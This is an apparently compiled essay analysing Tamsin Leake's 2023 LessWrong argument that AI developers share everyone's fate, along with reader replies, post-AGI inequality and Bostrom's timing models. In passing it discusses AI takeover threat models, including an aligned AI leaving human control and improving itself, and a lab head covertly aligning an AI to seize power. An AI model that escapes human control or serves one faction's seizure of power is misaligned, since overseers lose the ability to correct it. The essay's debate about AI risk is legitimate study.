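# Tamsin Leake's "We're all in this together": the argument that AI developers share everyone's fate

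## What the post says

"We're all in this together" is a short essay about the people who build advanced AI. The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake published it on 5 December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public discussion of AI risk, where it received 65 comments. Leake also posted it to a personal blog and the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay claims that if these developers build a superhuman AI with the wrong goals, they will die along with everyone else, and that if they get it right, they will benefit along with everyone else, with little extra for themselves. Leake infers from this shared-fate claim that the developers are mistaken rather than hostile, and that the way to deal with them is to reason with them.

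The argument uses the terms "superintelligence" and "alignment". *Superintelligence FAQ*, a lay introduction, defines a superintelligence as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human", which in discussions of AI usually means a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people would want it to pursue. Leake's own primer, *a casual intro to AI doom and alignment*, contrasts the worlds that such goals would lead to with worlds "in which we're all dead". The post concerns the AI labs, which build the most capable systems, and names OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

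### Leake, and the weeks before the post

In 2023 Leake was running Orthogonal, a non-profit research organisation in Europe. Leake signed its announcement, *Orthogonal*, as the group's founder and as a researcher funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. Leake's forum profile lists the role as co-founder and head of research. By 5 May 2023 Leake, under the username carado, had also published the group's plan, *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, so Leake had been with the group for at least seven months when the post appeared.

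Orthogonal wanted to write an AI's goal entirely in mathematics. Leake argued in the theory of change that a goal in ordinary words depends on how the AI interprets them, and an AI that keeps learning will keep revising its concepts. A mathematical goal would mean the same thing however clever the system became. The group's main candidate, QACI, takes one trustworthy person at one fixed moment and defines mathematically what that person would answer to a given message. An answer can call for further rounds, so the imaginary person has as long as the problem needs. The final answer becomes the AI's goal. Leake did not think the plan was likely to work, writing that it might save fewer than one in ten possible futures but was still the best available.

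The post came out just after a fight over who would run OpenAI. The company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, that the company announced a deal for Altman's return on 21 November, and that the return became official on the 29th, with a new board. Leake published the post six days later. It doesn't mention the firing, but its recurring example is the head of OpenAI, and it implied to anyone who had followed the dispute that Altman had gained very little by winning.

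### Mistake theory and conflict theory

Leake frames the argument with the terms "conflict theory" and "mistake theory", taken from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). Alexander credited them to a commenter called no_bear_so_low. According to the forum entry *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory*, they also echo an older contrast in academic sociology.

Mistake theory is the view that bad outcomes come mainly from people being wrong, so the remedy is to explain. Alexander compares this to doctors arguing over a patient's diagnosis. They all want the patient to recover, so they make progress by debating. Conflict theory is the view that bad outcomes come mainly from opposed interests, so the remedy is to win. Alexander's example is an employee who wants a raise. The employee and the boss can talk it over, but both know they are on opposite sides, and the result will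 depend mostly on how much power each has.

Leake opens by granting that history seems to favour conflict theory, since power, economics and politics have settled most of what happened, but answers "nope!" when it comes to AI. A conflict theorist would usually say that a powerful company's leaders understand their interests perfectly well and are pursuing them at everyone else's expense. The shared-fate claim is Leake's reason why that account fails here. If the leaders get nothing out of a catastrophe, and nothing special out of a success, they have no hidden interest for a conflict theorist to uncover.

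Alexander was more hesitant about mistake theory than Leake is. In 2018 he still thought it the more useful of the two views in general, but he was "less sure" than before and wanted people to argue it case by case. Leake's post is best read as an argument about one such case, and it doesn't depend on mistake theory being true of tax policy or labour disputes.

### The argument in eight steps

Leake wrote the post as loose prose with a good deal of repetition. Laid out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

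1. Almost everything about the future depends on which of two engineering problems people solve first: how to build a superintelligence, or how to build an aligned one.
2. If they first solve the problem of building just any superintelligence, everyone dies. If they first solve the problem of building an aligned one, everyone gets utopia.
3. These are nearly the only two outcomes.
4. Whoever launches the aligned superintelligence will influence the details of the utopia, but the details matter far less than whether there is a utopia at all.
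5. So the head of an AI lab gains and loses what everyone else does.
6. So people who raise the chance of the deadly outcome are acting against their own interests. They do it by mistake, in the belief that they are making the good outcome more likely.
7. So the task is to explain this to them, not to defeat them.
8. Money and position matter only for their effect on which problem people solve first.

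For a lab head and an ordinary person, the stakes as Leake sees them look like this:

| | Head of an AI lab | Ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| The years before either outcome | Wealth, power, a say in which problem comes first | An ordinary life, with little say |
| Unaligned superintelligence comes first | Dies | Dies |
| Aligned superintelligence comes first | Utopia, perhaps with some details to taste | Utopia |

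The columns differ clearly only in the top row, and Leake treats that row as negligible because it covers so little time.

### How the steps depend on one another

The claim that a lab head shares everyone's fate (step 5) covers both catastrophe and utopia. If a catastrophe kills everyone, as step 2 claims, it kills the lab head too. For the lab head to get no better a utopia than anyone else, the launcher's influence must also be a matter of detail (step 4). Both parts of the claim require that there be few other outcomes (step 3), since AI could otherwise make its owners very rich and leave the rest of the world roughly as it was.

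Some numbers, none of them Leake's, illustrate the claim about details. Suppose a lab head values death at 0, utopia at 100 and a utopia of their own design at 102. If letting a more careful group go first gives a 20 per cent chance of utopia, that option is worth 20 to the lab head. Launching first is worth 102 multiplied by its chance of success, so it is better only if rushing lowers the chance from 20 per cent by less than about 0.4 of a percentage point. Almost any real increase in danger would make it the worse choice, even for someone entirely selfish. But if the lab head valued their own version at 200, launching first would be worth as much as waiting even if it halved everyone's chance of survival.

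The argument allows for some difference between a lab head's utopia and everyone else's, but fails if the difference is large. Leake asserts that it is small for any of the launchers "currently on the table", and expects the reader to be very happy with what any of them would produce.

In other comments on the forum, Leake gives part of a reason. An AI could follow the considered wishes of one person or a small group and still serve everyone, provided that person or group wants everyone's wishes to count. This point is reasonable, and it explains why Leake isn't much worried about whose values an AI should have. But it supports a weaker claim than the one in the post. Leake allows in the same comments that many people would do this badly, and says the scheme needs only one person or group whom others could trust with it. The existence of such a person or group doesn't show that the people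 leading the race to build AI are suitable. The hardest question for the shared-fate claim is whether a lab head might end up much better off than everyone else.

The move from shared fate to mistake (step 6) depends on at least two further premises. One is that the labs are making the deadly outcome more likely. Leake states this flatly, but a lab head would dispute it, perhaps by arguing that a careful company at the front is better than a careless one. Another is that people who act against their own interests must be confused about them. They might instead be weak-willed, or trapped in a race that nobody can leave on their own. For the same reason, the employee who understands the danger and keeps working is a difficult case for the argument.

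Leake makes the point more sharply in a forum comment. People usually sort companies into those that benefit both themselves and the public, and those that benefit themselves while harming the public. Leake argues that the AI labs belong to a third category that most people overlook, organisations that work against everyone's interests, including their own. Leake thinks the public has trouble believing in the danger because anyone who assumes that the labs know their own interests will conclude that they can't be about to kill themselves.

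Leake offers little evidence about the developers' motives, though what there is supports the argument. In the primer, Leake describes the developers as people who find AI cool and believe it will improve the world, and who aren't in it "even that much for profit". OpenAI's announcement of Altman's return fits this description. In it, Altman says he feels "so, so good" about the company's chances of achieving its mission, which the new chair, Bret Taylor, describes as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. But a chief executive in the middle of a crisis would write this whether or not he meant it.

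### Explaining, and to whom

Even if the developers are mistaken, it doesn't follow that explanation is the remedy (step 7), because explanation doesn't correct every mistake. Leake makes two concessions here. Getting a hearing with the leaders of a lab depends on "economics and politics and the like", so some of what conflict theorists describe still applies. And some of those leaders may absorb their beliefs from the people around them, in which case a good argument will do less than a change in the surrounding opinion. Leake considers this still far from conflict, which seems fair, but it also differs from doctors debating a diagnosis.

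Leake doesn't use Alexander's distinction between "easy" and "hard" mistake theorists, which would have helped. Easy mistake theorists think problems come from people getting simple things wrong. Hard mistake theorists think the questions are complicated and the evidence is limited. In the post, Leake sounds like an easy mistake theorist who thinks the people in charge are confused and probably haven't thought hard enough. Yet in the primer, Leake describes alignment research as "very confused", a field whose members "largely don't know what we're doing" and can't agree on what a solution would need. If the specialists are that confused, a lab head who remains unconvinced may have made a hard mistake, or no mistake at all.

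The "explaining" is also meant for a narrower audience than the title suggests, in practice a few dozen people at most. In an undated comment on their profile page, Leake hopes that convincing only the current heads of the major labs might gain most of the time that is available. Leake is much warier of alarming the public. The theory of change includes the worry that wider awareness of AI risk will lead more people, or even governments, to notice how powerful AI is and join the race.

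The claim about money and position (step 8) follows from the premises that there are two possible outcomes and that the details matter little, so it would hold even if every lab head were malicious and beyond persuasion. Leake applies it to readers too, telling them that their savings will be useless whether everyone dies or everyone gets utopia, so the only thing worth spending them on is a better chance of utopia.

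Leake makes one exception, for the "next 0 to 5 years", which is also the post's estimate of how much time is left. That window closes in December 2028. As of late 2026, the estimate looks reasonable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work by the end of that year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that faster AI research needn't lead so quickly to progress in everything else. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, a little outside Leake's window, according to a round-up by Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*.

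### What the post leaves out

The post's largest omission is that it never argues that unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. The claim appears only in a parenthesis, "if solved first, everyone dies forever", though everything else in the post depends on it. Leake was writing for LessWrong, where most readers had already seen the argument. Leake had also made it at more length in the primer.

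Leake argues, roughly, that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI pursue any specific goal, let alone one that covers everything people care about. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, an idea known as the orthogonality thesis. So the first AI that is very good at pursuing a goal will very probably pursue one that people don't want. Whatever that goal is, more matter and energy will help the AI achieve it. This tendency of very different goals to require the same means is called instrumental convergence. Humans and everything they value are made of matter and energy that the AI could put to other uses.

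Each link is open to dispute. Leake acknowledges this in the primer, disclaiming "absolute confidence" at the start and admitting that no short piece could answer all the objections. The post includes none of this caution. The omission matters for the shared-fate claim because the bottom rows of the table are only as certain as this chain. A lab head who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent isn't obviously acting against self-interest, and could accept everything Leake writes about dying together and still carry on as before.

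The phrase "solved first" depends on an unstated second assumption. Anyone who can build an aligned superintelligence can also build a superintelligence, so the outcome depends on whether somebody builds a dangerous one before a safe one is running. Even having a safe one first isn't quite enough. Leake points out in the primer that one group could find a way to make AI safe and another could still build a dangerous system later, through ignorance, carelessness or a botched attempt at the same method. The good outcome therefore requires either that everyone use the safe method correctly or that the first aligned AI be powerful enough to protect the world permanently. Leake hopes for the second, and writes in the theory of change that the AI would have to leave human control and improve itself enormously to save anyone. Someone who expects a slower transition, with many systems of middling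 power and many chances to correct errors, will find the choice between utopia and extinction much less stark.

Leake does not explicitly demand in the post that anyone stop. Leake writes that the "correct actions" would serve the developers' interests as well as everyone else's, but never says what they are. A sympathetic reader at a lab could take them to mean closing the company, slowing it down, or moving its researchers from making AI more capable to making it safe. In a separate forum comment, Leake recommends donating to organisations that try to slow AI progress, such as PauseAI, but the post doesn't mention any such group.

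## How readers replied, and Leake's call for the labs to shut down

"We're all in this together" scored 69 points on LessWrong and got more comments than any other post from the previous three days, apart from the site's open thread. The only person to reply to the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed "completely" with Leake, but wanted a worldwide halt to work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can), which Leake had not asked for.

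The commenter wanted the halt to last at least 50 years. They thought society was too confused and irrational to handle AGI, and should first achieve world peace, a fairer economy and farming without animal deaths. Work on narrow systems such as the chess program Stockfish could continue. Governments everywhere would have to enforce the ban strictly, since gaps in enforcement would push research towards criminal groups and rogue actors. The commenter accepted Leake's whole diagnosis but put the chance of an effective ban at roughly zero.

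The commenter also acknowledged that under a long pause, anyone now older than about ten would age and die as people always have, and only later generations might see utopia. Leake's choice between death and utopia leaves this possibility out, since a 50-year pause would give most developers an ordinary life and an ordinary death. Suppose a selfish 40-year-old developer values that ordinary life at 1, an early death at 0, and utopia at 100 because a superintelligence might end ageing. For that person, racing ahead beats the pause if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of working. Developers share everyone's interest in a delay they can expect to outlive, but a much longer one would set the interests of middle-aged people against those of their grandchildren.

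### What Leake asked the labs to do

Later that month, Leake argued in a second post that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations working to make AI more capable should shut down. Leake said this would be best for nearly everyone, including the people who work there.

Leake opposes building "powerful AI", a term that covers two kinds of system. One can steer the world towards its goals so forcefully that nobody can stop it. The other can kill everyone without having any goals, for example by designing a supervirus while connected to a machine that prints proteins. As in the primer, Leake argues that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Because the labs are working towards one, Leake says they should close, or at least stop all capabilities work and work only on alignment.

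Leake answers two objections. The first is that China would carry on if the labs shut down. Leake replies that China doesn't know how to build a safe system either, and that killing everyone before China does wouldn't help. The second is that a lab's own alignment plan will succeed. Leake says that it might with enough care and time, but that it won't because the labs are moving too fast and will build the deadly system before the safe one.

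Leake cites as evidence a standard for AGI projects written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger from AI. In an adequate project, someone with a deep understanding of alignment leads the technical work and has almost unlimited authority inside the organisation. Everyone expects alignment to be terribly hard. The project aims for the least capable AGI that could stop the next project from destroying the world. Leake thinks none of the major labs looks remotely like this. The standard is the most useful part of the post because an outsider can compare a real company with it. But the comparison will alarm only people who already think alignment is about as hard as Yudkowsky does.

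### Small contributions and staff on the inside

Leake also calls on small developers to shut down, along with organisations that supply the field with tools and models, such as EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Leake argues that people at a small developer presumably believe they can make real progress towards powerful AI, and that if they're right, they are doing real damage. The size of the damage doesn't matter, Leake adds, because even a slight reduction in the chance of everyone dying is in each person's own interest.

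This depends on whose lives the person counts. Suppose one engineer's resignation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, which is a very strong reason to resign for anyone who cares about strangers. The engineer's own risk of death would fall by one in a million, a risk people accept on a long drive. Losing a chance at utopia makes the risk worse, perhaps by a hundred times, but a selfish engineer might still prefer the salary.

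Leake avoids this problem by treating the salary as worth nothing, as the first post treats savings. Ignoring a few years of extra wealth is reasonable for the head of a lab, whose decisions might change the odds by whole percentage points. But for an engineer at a supplier, the wealth and the effect on the odds are both small, and Leake can't ignore one while counting the other. Leake presents the argument about small contributions as an appeal to self-interest, and it mostly fails as one, though it works as an appeal to conscience.

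Some staff stay because they hope to do good from the inside. Leake replies that a safety team is useless unless it can halt work on capabilities, and that there's no reason to expect a team that hasn't done so to win the second-best or third-best measure either. This doesn't follow, because closing the company is the hardest thing a safety team could ask for, and a team that can't get it might still delay a release. Infection-control staff, for example, can close a hospital ward without having the power to close the hospital. Leake had better grounds for pessimism at OpenAI, where even the board had just failed to keep Altman out after dismissing him.

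Leake advises staff to quit or to slow the organisation down by pressing for more safety checks and by "being totally unproductive at technical work". The last suggestion fits badly with the first post, because a secret go-slow is a tactic for workers whose interests conflict with their employer's, and Leake had denied that any such conflict existed. It could also backfire, because managers who suspected deliberate stalling would have a reason to distrust anyone who asked for another safety check, including people trying to explain the danger honestly.

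### How certain the danger is

The longest argument in the second post's 22 comments was about Leake's certainty. One reader complained that the post gave little or no justification for its most important claims, including that killing everyone is the default and that the labs' plans will fail. The reader said that if Leake didn't want to repeat the arguments, the post could at least have linked to them.

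Another critic, who works on AI risk full-time, went further and wrote that no argument by anyone justified Leake's level of confidence. This critic agreed that AI might end civilisation, but listed work by informed people who disagreed with Leake. For instance, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope had developed shard theory, which challenges the idea that an AI would single-mindedly maximise some goal. Many of the older arguments for an AI takeover depend on that idea.

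The critic also argued that ChatGPT does what people mean, not what they literally say, and so is better aligned than Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had predicted. In the critic's view, developers had got the system to act on what people want as well as to understand it, so the common reply that an AI may know what people want without caring missed the point. That success is some evidence against Leake's claim that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. It's weaker evidence about a system that people could no longer correct. One of Leake's defenders replied that GPT-4 was safe only because it was weak.

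The same defender argued that an AI that was 99.999999 per cent aligned would still kill everyone before long if it took billions of actions a minute. One failure in 100 million actions does come to at least ten failures a minute at that rate. But the conclusion depends on some of those failures being fatal to everyone, and the defender doesn't show that they would be.

The defender also conceded that nobody puts the chance of doom at 100 per cent, and argued only for 50 per cent or more. An even chance that everyone dies is still ample reason to stop, as Leake demands, but the concession undermines the reply about China. Who builds the AI first makes no difference if catastrophe is certain, but it can matter a great deal if it isn't. Suppose a careful lab's AI would have a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a careless rival's would have a 60 per cent chance. If each is equally likely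 to finish first, the overall risk is 50 per cent. If the careful lab closes and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 60 per cent. Closing helps only if it changes what the rival does or persuades a government to intervene.

A third critic made a similar point about countries, arguing that superintelligence might be dangerous without being automatically fatal, and that China's getting there first could then make a bad outcome worse. A country that had fallen behind would also have less to bargain with when seeking an international agreement. Leake's case is therefore much stronger as a demand that all the labs stop together than as advice to any one of them.

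The same commenter found it condescending to tell people to leave prestigious jobs for their own good "(rather than, say, quit smoking)". The comparison helps Leake's argument more than the commenter intended, because smoking is a case where an outsider can sometimes know a stranger's interests better than the stranger does. But Leake's case is harder to make, because the evidence about AI isn't yet as overwhelming as the evidence about smoking.

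### Explaining, demanding and accusing

In the second post, Leake calls for the labs to shut down, a demand missing from the first. The tone is also less like that of doctors settling a diagnosis. Leake addresses anyone who works at a lab, not just a few leaders, and tells them to "stop making excuses".

Shared fate also does not favour explaining the danger to developers over forcing them to stop. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an earlier call to "shut it all down", warns policymakers that their own children will die too if they carry on as usual. It shares Leake's premise but proposes that countries restrict large AI training runs, even at some risk of nuclear war. Under that plan, the danger is explained to governments so that they can overrule the developers.

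A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A frontier AI company should shut down*, repeats Leake's demand but gives more attention to practical objections. It argues that a company that closed could still do much safety research on existing models, and could make deals with other companies for access to newer ones. Investors might sue, but the author believes that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, could legally shut down, and is less sure about OpenAI. The author also asks people who would support a shutdown under some conditions, but not yet, to say what those conditions are. This is a better way to begin persuading people than Leake's, because a lab head who rejects the demand can still answer the question, and others can later check whether the conditions have been met.

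A LessWrong commenter has proposed that, short of shutting down, people at the labs could say publicly that they would rather everyone stopped, themselves included, and that they continue only because others are allowed to. A careful lab could do this without letting a careless one take the lead.

In the first post, Leake insists that AI developers are confused and not evil, but in an undated comment Leake calls OpenAI "unambiguously evil" for marketing a product that set off public excitement and drew in many companies with no interest in safety. Leake sees no good reason for doing this except short-term greed, and adds that it makes OpenAI's own people more likely to die too. Leake also describes creating a competitive market for chatbots as "devastating the commons in order to make a quick buck", where the commons is the time everyone has left to solve alignment.

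Some readers replied that OpenAI hadn't expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Leake answered that causing such a result by accident would still be vastly irresponsible. Another reader told Leake to look at the incentives of the people inside the company instead of treating it as a single black box.

Greedy developers still share everyone's fate, since they too can die of the consequences. But explanation is less likely to change a greedy person's behavior than a confused person's. Someone who believes that a product will save the world may change course on learning that it won't, while someone who wants the money now may find the same argument plausible and release the product anyway. If Leake's comments are right about OpenAI's motives, the first post relies too heavily on reasoning with the company's leaders.

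### The charge of overconfidence

Leake also responded to people who had called some of Leake's recent posts overconfident. Leake used to sound more or less confident depending on how much they expected readers to agree, partly out of politeness, and on the apparent consensus, so as not to seem strange. Now they report what they believe and how strongly. Because they hedge when in doubt, they think honesty requires them to sound confident when they are.

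Leake's reason is that discussion of AI suffers from double-counting. Suppose two people study a question and eight others adopt their conclusion. A newcomer who asks all ten will seem to hear ten independent opinions, though only two people have studied the question. If Leake moved towards the average before speaking, the newcomer would learn even less. Leake therefore recommends that people write down their own views on AI before reading anyone else's.

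This is a good reason for Leake not to imitate the consensus, but it doesn't answer the critics of the second post. They wanted reasons for the strongest claims and some engagement with the people who had argued against them, not for Leake to average in other people's opinions. A sincere belief can still be much too strong. Leake could have stated a sincere belief and still answered the critics by giving a probability and saying which counterarguments hadn't changed it. That matters more when the post tells people to resign, because they need to know how likely Leake is to be right as well as how sure Leake feels.

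In another of these short posts, Leake writes that it's often easier to find the answer to a technical question than to work out why other people get it wrong. Other minds are too large to model fully, so people "fill in the details with projection" and often get them wrong. That is a good reason to be less sure of the first post's claim that the lab heads are confused, since it's a guess about what a few strangers are thinking.

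## The head of an AI company: would power or money still matter?

In *We're all in this together*, Leake claims that the head of OpenAI won't get a "shinier utopia" than anyone else. A shared risk of death doesn't establish this, because people who would lose the same thing can still gain very different things. If a treasure ship sinks, the captain drowns with the crew, but a captain who owns all the treasure will sail through worse weather than the crew would choose.

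### Wealth once AI does the work

Leake says that money will be useless after superintelligence. L Rudolf L (2024) argues roughly the opposite in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. "Capital" here means productive things such as factories and data centres, and the money that buys them. At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy, because investors struggle to recognise the best people, and those people often care more about their work than about pay. Once AI does the work, anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of the best AI researcher, and the copies won't turn down dull jobs. Money then buys results more easily than ever, while people who work for a living lose most of their bargaining power.

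Workers would lose leverage over governments too. For two centuries, states have needed educated and fairly contented workers to be strong. A state whose economy and army ran on AI could ignore a general strike. Governments could still pay everyone a generous income, so L Rudolf L isn't predicting poverty, and compares the best case to a much richer and more unequal Norway. But L Rudolf L fears that whoever is on top when AI arrives will stay there. L Rudolf L even suggests that politically gifted people should skip government, rise in an organisation where such gifts are rare, and wait for AI employees to make technical skill unnecessary. L Rudolf L's example is Sam Altman.

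Scott Alexander, whose terms Leake borrowed, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* with eight reasons for doubt. One is that a benevolent AI might level out old fortunes. Alexander isn't hopeful about this, because a company always has an interest in telling its AI to obey the company, and a government in telling it to obey the government. Alexander is more hopeful about taxes. Voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of economic growth may be less willing to tolerate them once they are immortal and no longer work. If taxes kept fortunes growing more slowly than the economy, wealth would eventually even out.

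By January 2026 Alexander was more dismissive. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes rule by a few oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of plenty. Alexander tells readers they'd be fine even there, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. That should reassure readers, but it doesn't help Leake's argument, because the lab head in this scenario owns far more than they do.

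### What a lab head could want more of

Whether galaxies are much better than a moon depends on what their owner wants. One commenter on L Rudolf L's essay pointed out that a person with a whole planet would live hardly any better than a person with half of one. Extra wealth soon stops adding comfort, but other commenters named uses for it that might not run out so quickly. More energy could sustain a longer life, and money might buy intelligence or vigour once technology can alter people.

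The wish to shape the future would also persist. In a forum comment, Leake distinguishes "personal" values, about the kind of place one wants to live in, from "global" values, about what the whole cosmos should be like. A lab head who mostly wants a pleasant life would get nearly all of it from anybody's utopia, so Leake is right that the details hardly matter to that person. But a lab head with a grand vision might value their own version so much more that they would accept a large extra risk of death to launch first.

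So a visionary may be more dangerous than a merely greedy person. This is awkward for Leake, who thinks most developers are idealists. Two idealists who want incompatible futures have opposed interests even if neither is confused. They conflict less if both mainly want other people to flourish, as many idealists do, but their ideas of flourishing may still differ.

### Money is not the same as control

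Leake treats money, power and a senior job at a lab as equally useless after superintelligence. *On owning galaxies*, a LessWrong post, gives a good reason to treat money and power differently. Property lasts only while somebody strong enough enforces it; the Aztecs, for example, lost their gold to the Spanish. A superintelligence, or whoever commanded it, would be stronger than any court, so OpenAI shares might buy nothing. But the same reasoning makes command of the AI more valuable. The post asks whether a chief executive who had aligned an AI to their own wishes would step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss them.

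In the comments, Alexander replied that a lab head would find this very hard to arrange. Companies train their models to follow a written specification, which is broadly to serve users and obey the law. To change it secretly, Altman would need a compliant and extremely competent alignment team, but several of OpenAI's past teams have left and criticised him in public. A lab head who tried it would also risk prison, when he could become a trillionaire just by waiting.

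One critic answered that a trillion dollars is nothing compared with ruling everything, and that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people. Another asked whether a whole company might align its AI to the company's interests at everyone else's expense. This version is more worrying because nobody would have to plot against their colleagues, and many of the people Alexander relies on to object would share the gains.

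Either version requires an AI that reliably obeys somebody. Leake thinks nobody knows how to build one, in which case a lab head who tried to seize power with AI would die too. The temptation would be strongest for one who believed alignment was nearly solved.

### The launcher Leake has in mind

Leake's main answer to the worry that whoever launches the AI might be selfish is to have it follow the considered wishes, or "coherent extrapolated volition", of someone who cares about everyone's considered wishes. Leake accepts that power might corrupt an idealist, but argues that this person could use the extrapolation process to design a better one, more likely to preserve the values they held before launch, and could also defer to other people. Leake thinks a few people at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, could plausibly manage this.

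Leake also proposes that the AI divide the results by weighting people according to the influence they would have had if history had gone fairly, ignoring whatever they gained by abuse or seizing power. Vladimir Putin would get some of what he wants, but no more for having ruled Russia ruthlessly. Under this rule, a lab head couldn't turn a lead in AI into a larger share of the future.

In another comment, Leake suggests that the shares might even favour people who stayed away from the labs. An aligned superintelligence might honour an unspoken bargain with people who avoided making its existence less likely, for instance by declining to help OpenAI. This is speculative, but if it's right, a reckless lab head would do worse than other people in utopia.

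All this assumes that whoever launches the AI cares about everyone, keeps caring once in power, and chooses a method that gives up their own advantage. Leake's confidence in the current candidates therefore depends on a judgement of a few people's characters.

Whoever launches the AI must also be free to choose whose values it serves, and even a lab head with excellent values might not be. An authoritarian government that understood what a lab had built could seize the lab and use the AI to stay in power permanently. Elected governments also put pressure on labs. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), the Pentagon tried in January 2026 to change its contract with Anthropic to allow "all lawful purposes", and refused when the company asked for guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and weapons with no human in the loop.

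Leake has considered the possibility of an AI aligned to cruel values. Some people who fear extreme suffering might prefer an unaligned AI that kills everyone to the risk of an AI that torments them. Leake replies that compassionate values are likely enough, and cruel ones unlikely enough, that killing everyone to avoid that risk isn't worth it. That seems right, but Leake's reply still allows for a third kind of outcome, worse than death, which the post leaves out.

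### Between extinction and utopia

Leake argues that there should be almost nothing between the two outcomes. Any lasting problem either grows until it consumes everything, which is a slower extinction, or is small enough for aligned superintelligences and cooperating humans to remove. A problem that neither grew nor was removed would be in "a very fragile equilibrium".

This works fairly well for things that spread, such as war or runaway competition, but badly for inequality. In Alexander's summary of L Rudolf L's argument, everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. Someone with a million times another person's wealth would still have a million times as much after both fortunes grew a thousandfold. The relative gap would neither grow nor close by itself, and the people able to close it might not want to. Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster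 who apply Thomas Piketty's work on inequality to full automation, instead expect the gap to keep widening until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control the galaxies.

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a future most people would call utopian could still fall far short of the best one because of a single moral mistake. This possibility matters a great deal to anyone who cares how the future goes overall, but it has less bearing on the shared-fate claim, because a selfish lab head would be happy to live in a flawed utopia.

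For most people, a rich but very unequal world is close enough to utopia that Leake's two outcomes still describe fairly well what they have at stake. But a lab head might do far better in that world than in a fair one, so the two outcomes are a poor guide to the lab head's stakes.

### Gambling on a longer life

Even a lab head who expected no special reward could have a selfish reason to hurry, because a successful superintelligence might end ageing. Suppose someone has 40 years of ordinary life left and would live 1,000 years if aligned AI arrived. Building superintelligence now carries a 90 per cent risk of killing everyone. After 20 years of safety work the risk would be 20 per cent, but the person has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving those 20 years.

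| Choice | Chance of living to enjoy aligned AI | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it | None | 40 |
| Build it now | 10% | 100 |
| Wait 20 years | 40% | 400, plus about 15 lived during the wait |

If the only alternative is never building it, this person should accept a 90 per cent risk of death, or any risk up to 96 per cent. The gamble is a bad choice because they could wait instead, not because they share everyone's fate. Waiting is better as long as 20 years of work would bring the risk below about 83 per cent. But an older person with only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the wait could expect fewer than 100 years from waiting, with 80 coming after the wait and fewer than 20 during it, and should selfishly prefer to build now.

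In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this choice in detail, considering only the interests of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching at once lengthens their expected lives unless the risk of annihilation is above about 97 per cent.

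Bostrom then adds the option of delay. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, p₀ the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The wait that gives the longest expected life is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In the example above, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,000, p₀ is 0.9 and r is about 0.075. The best wait is about 17 and a half years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 24 per cent. After that, another year of safety work reduces the risk by less than the person's chance of dying of something else that year. But if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately. A selfish lab head who believed the risk was 20 per cent would accept that chance of killing everyone without being mistaken about their own interests.

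Most people don't value years so evenly, though. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Some of the paper's models allow for this with a standard formula that assumes modest caution. In the example, this cuts the advantage of building now over never building from two and a half times to about 8 per cent.

Bostrom also finds that the old, sick and poor should want superintelligence sooner than the healthy and comfortable. By that reasoning, a wealthy, healthy lab head should be more patient than most people. But Bostrom sets aside the "profits and glory" that might go to whoever launches superintelligence, which could make a lab head less patient. He suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing before full deployment, perhaps for months or a few years, while researchers study the actual system.

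*Optimal timing for superintelligence* endorses no particular policy, and Bostrom wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that its viewpoint was not the one he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

This viewpoint's biggest omission is future generations, who could benefit from a delay too long for people now middle-aged to outlive. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

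On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address people who would take the gamble. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false choice, because medical research can continue without superintelligence, with help from narrow AI. He says that people who would risk everyone's life for their own immortality are guilty of "mustache-twirling villainy", but that they too would get better odds by signing up for brain preservation, since an AI able to make people immortal could almost certainly revive a well-preserved brain.

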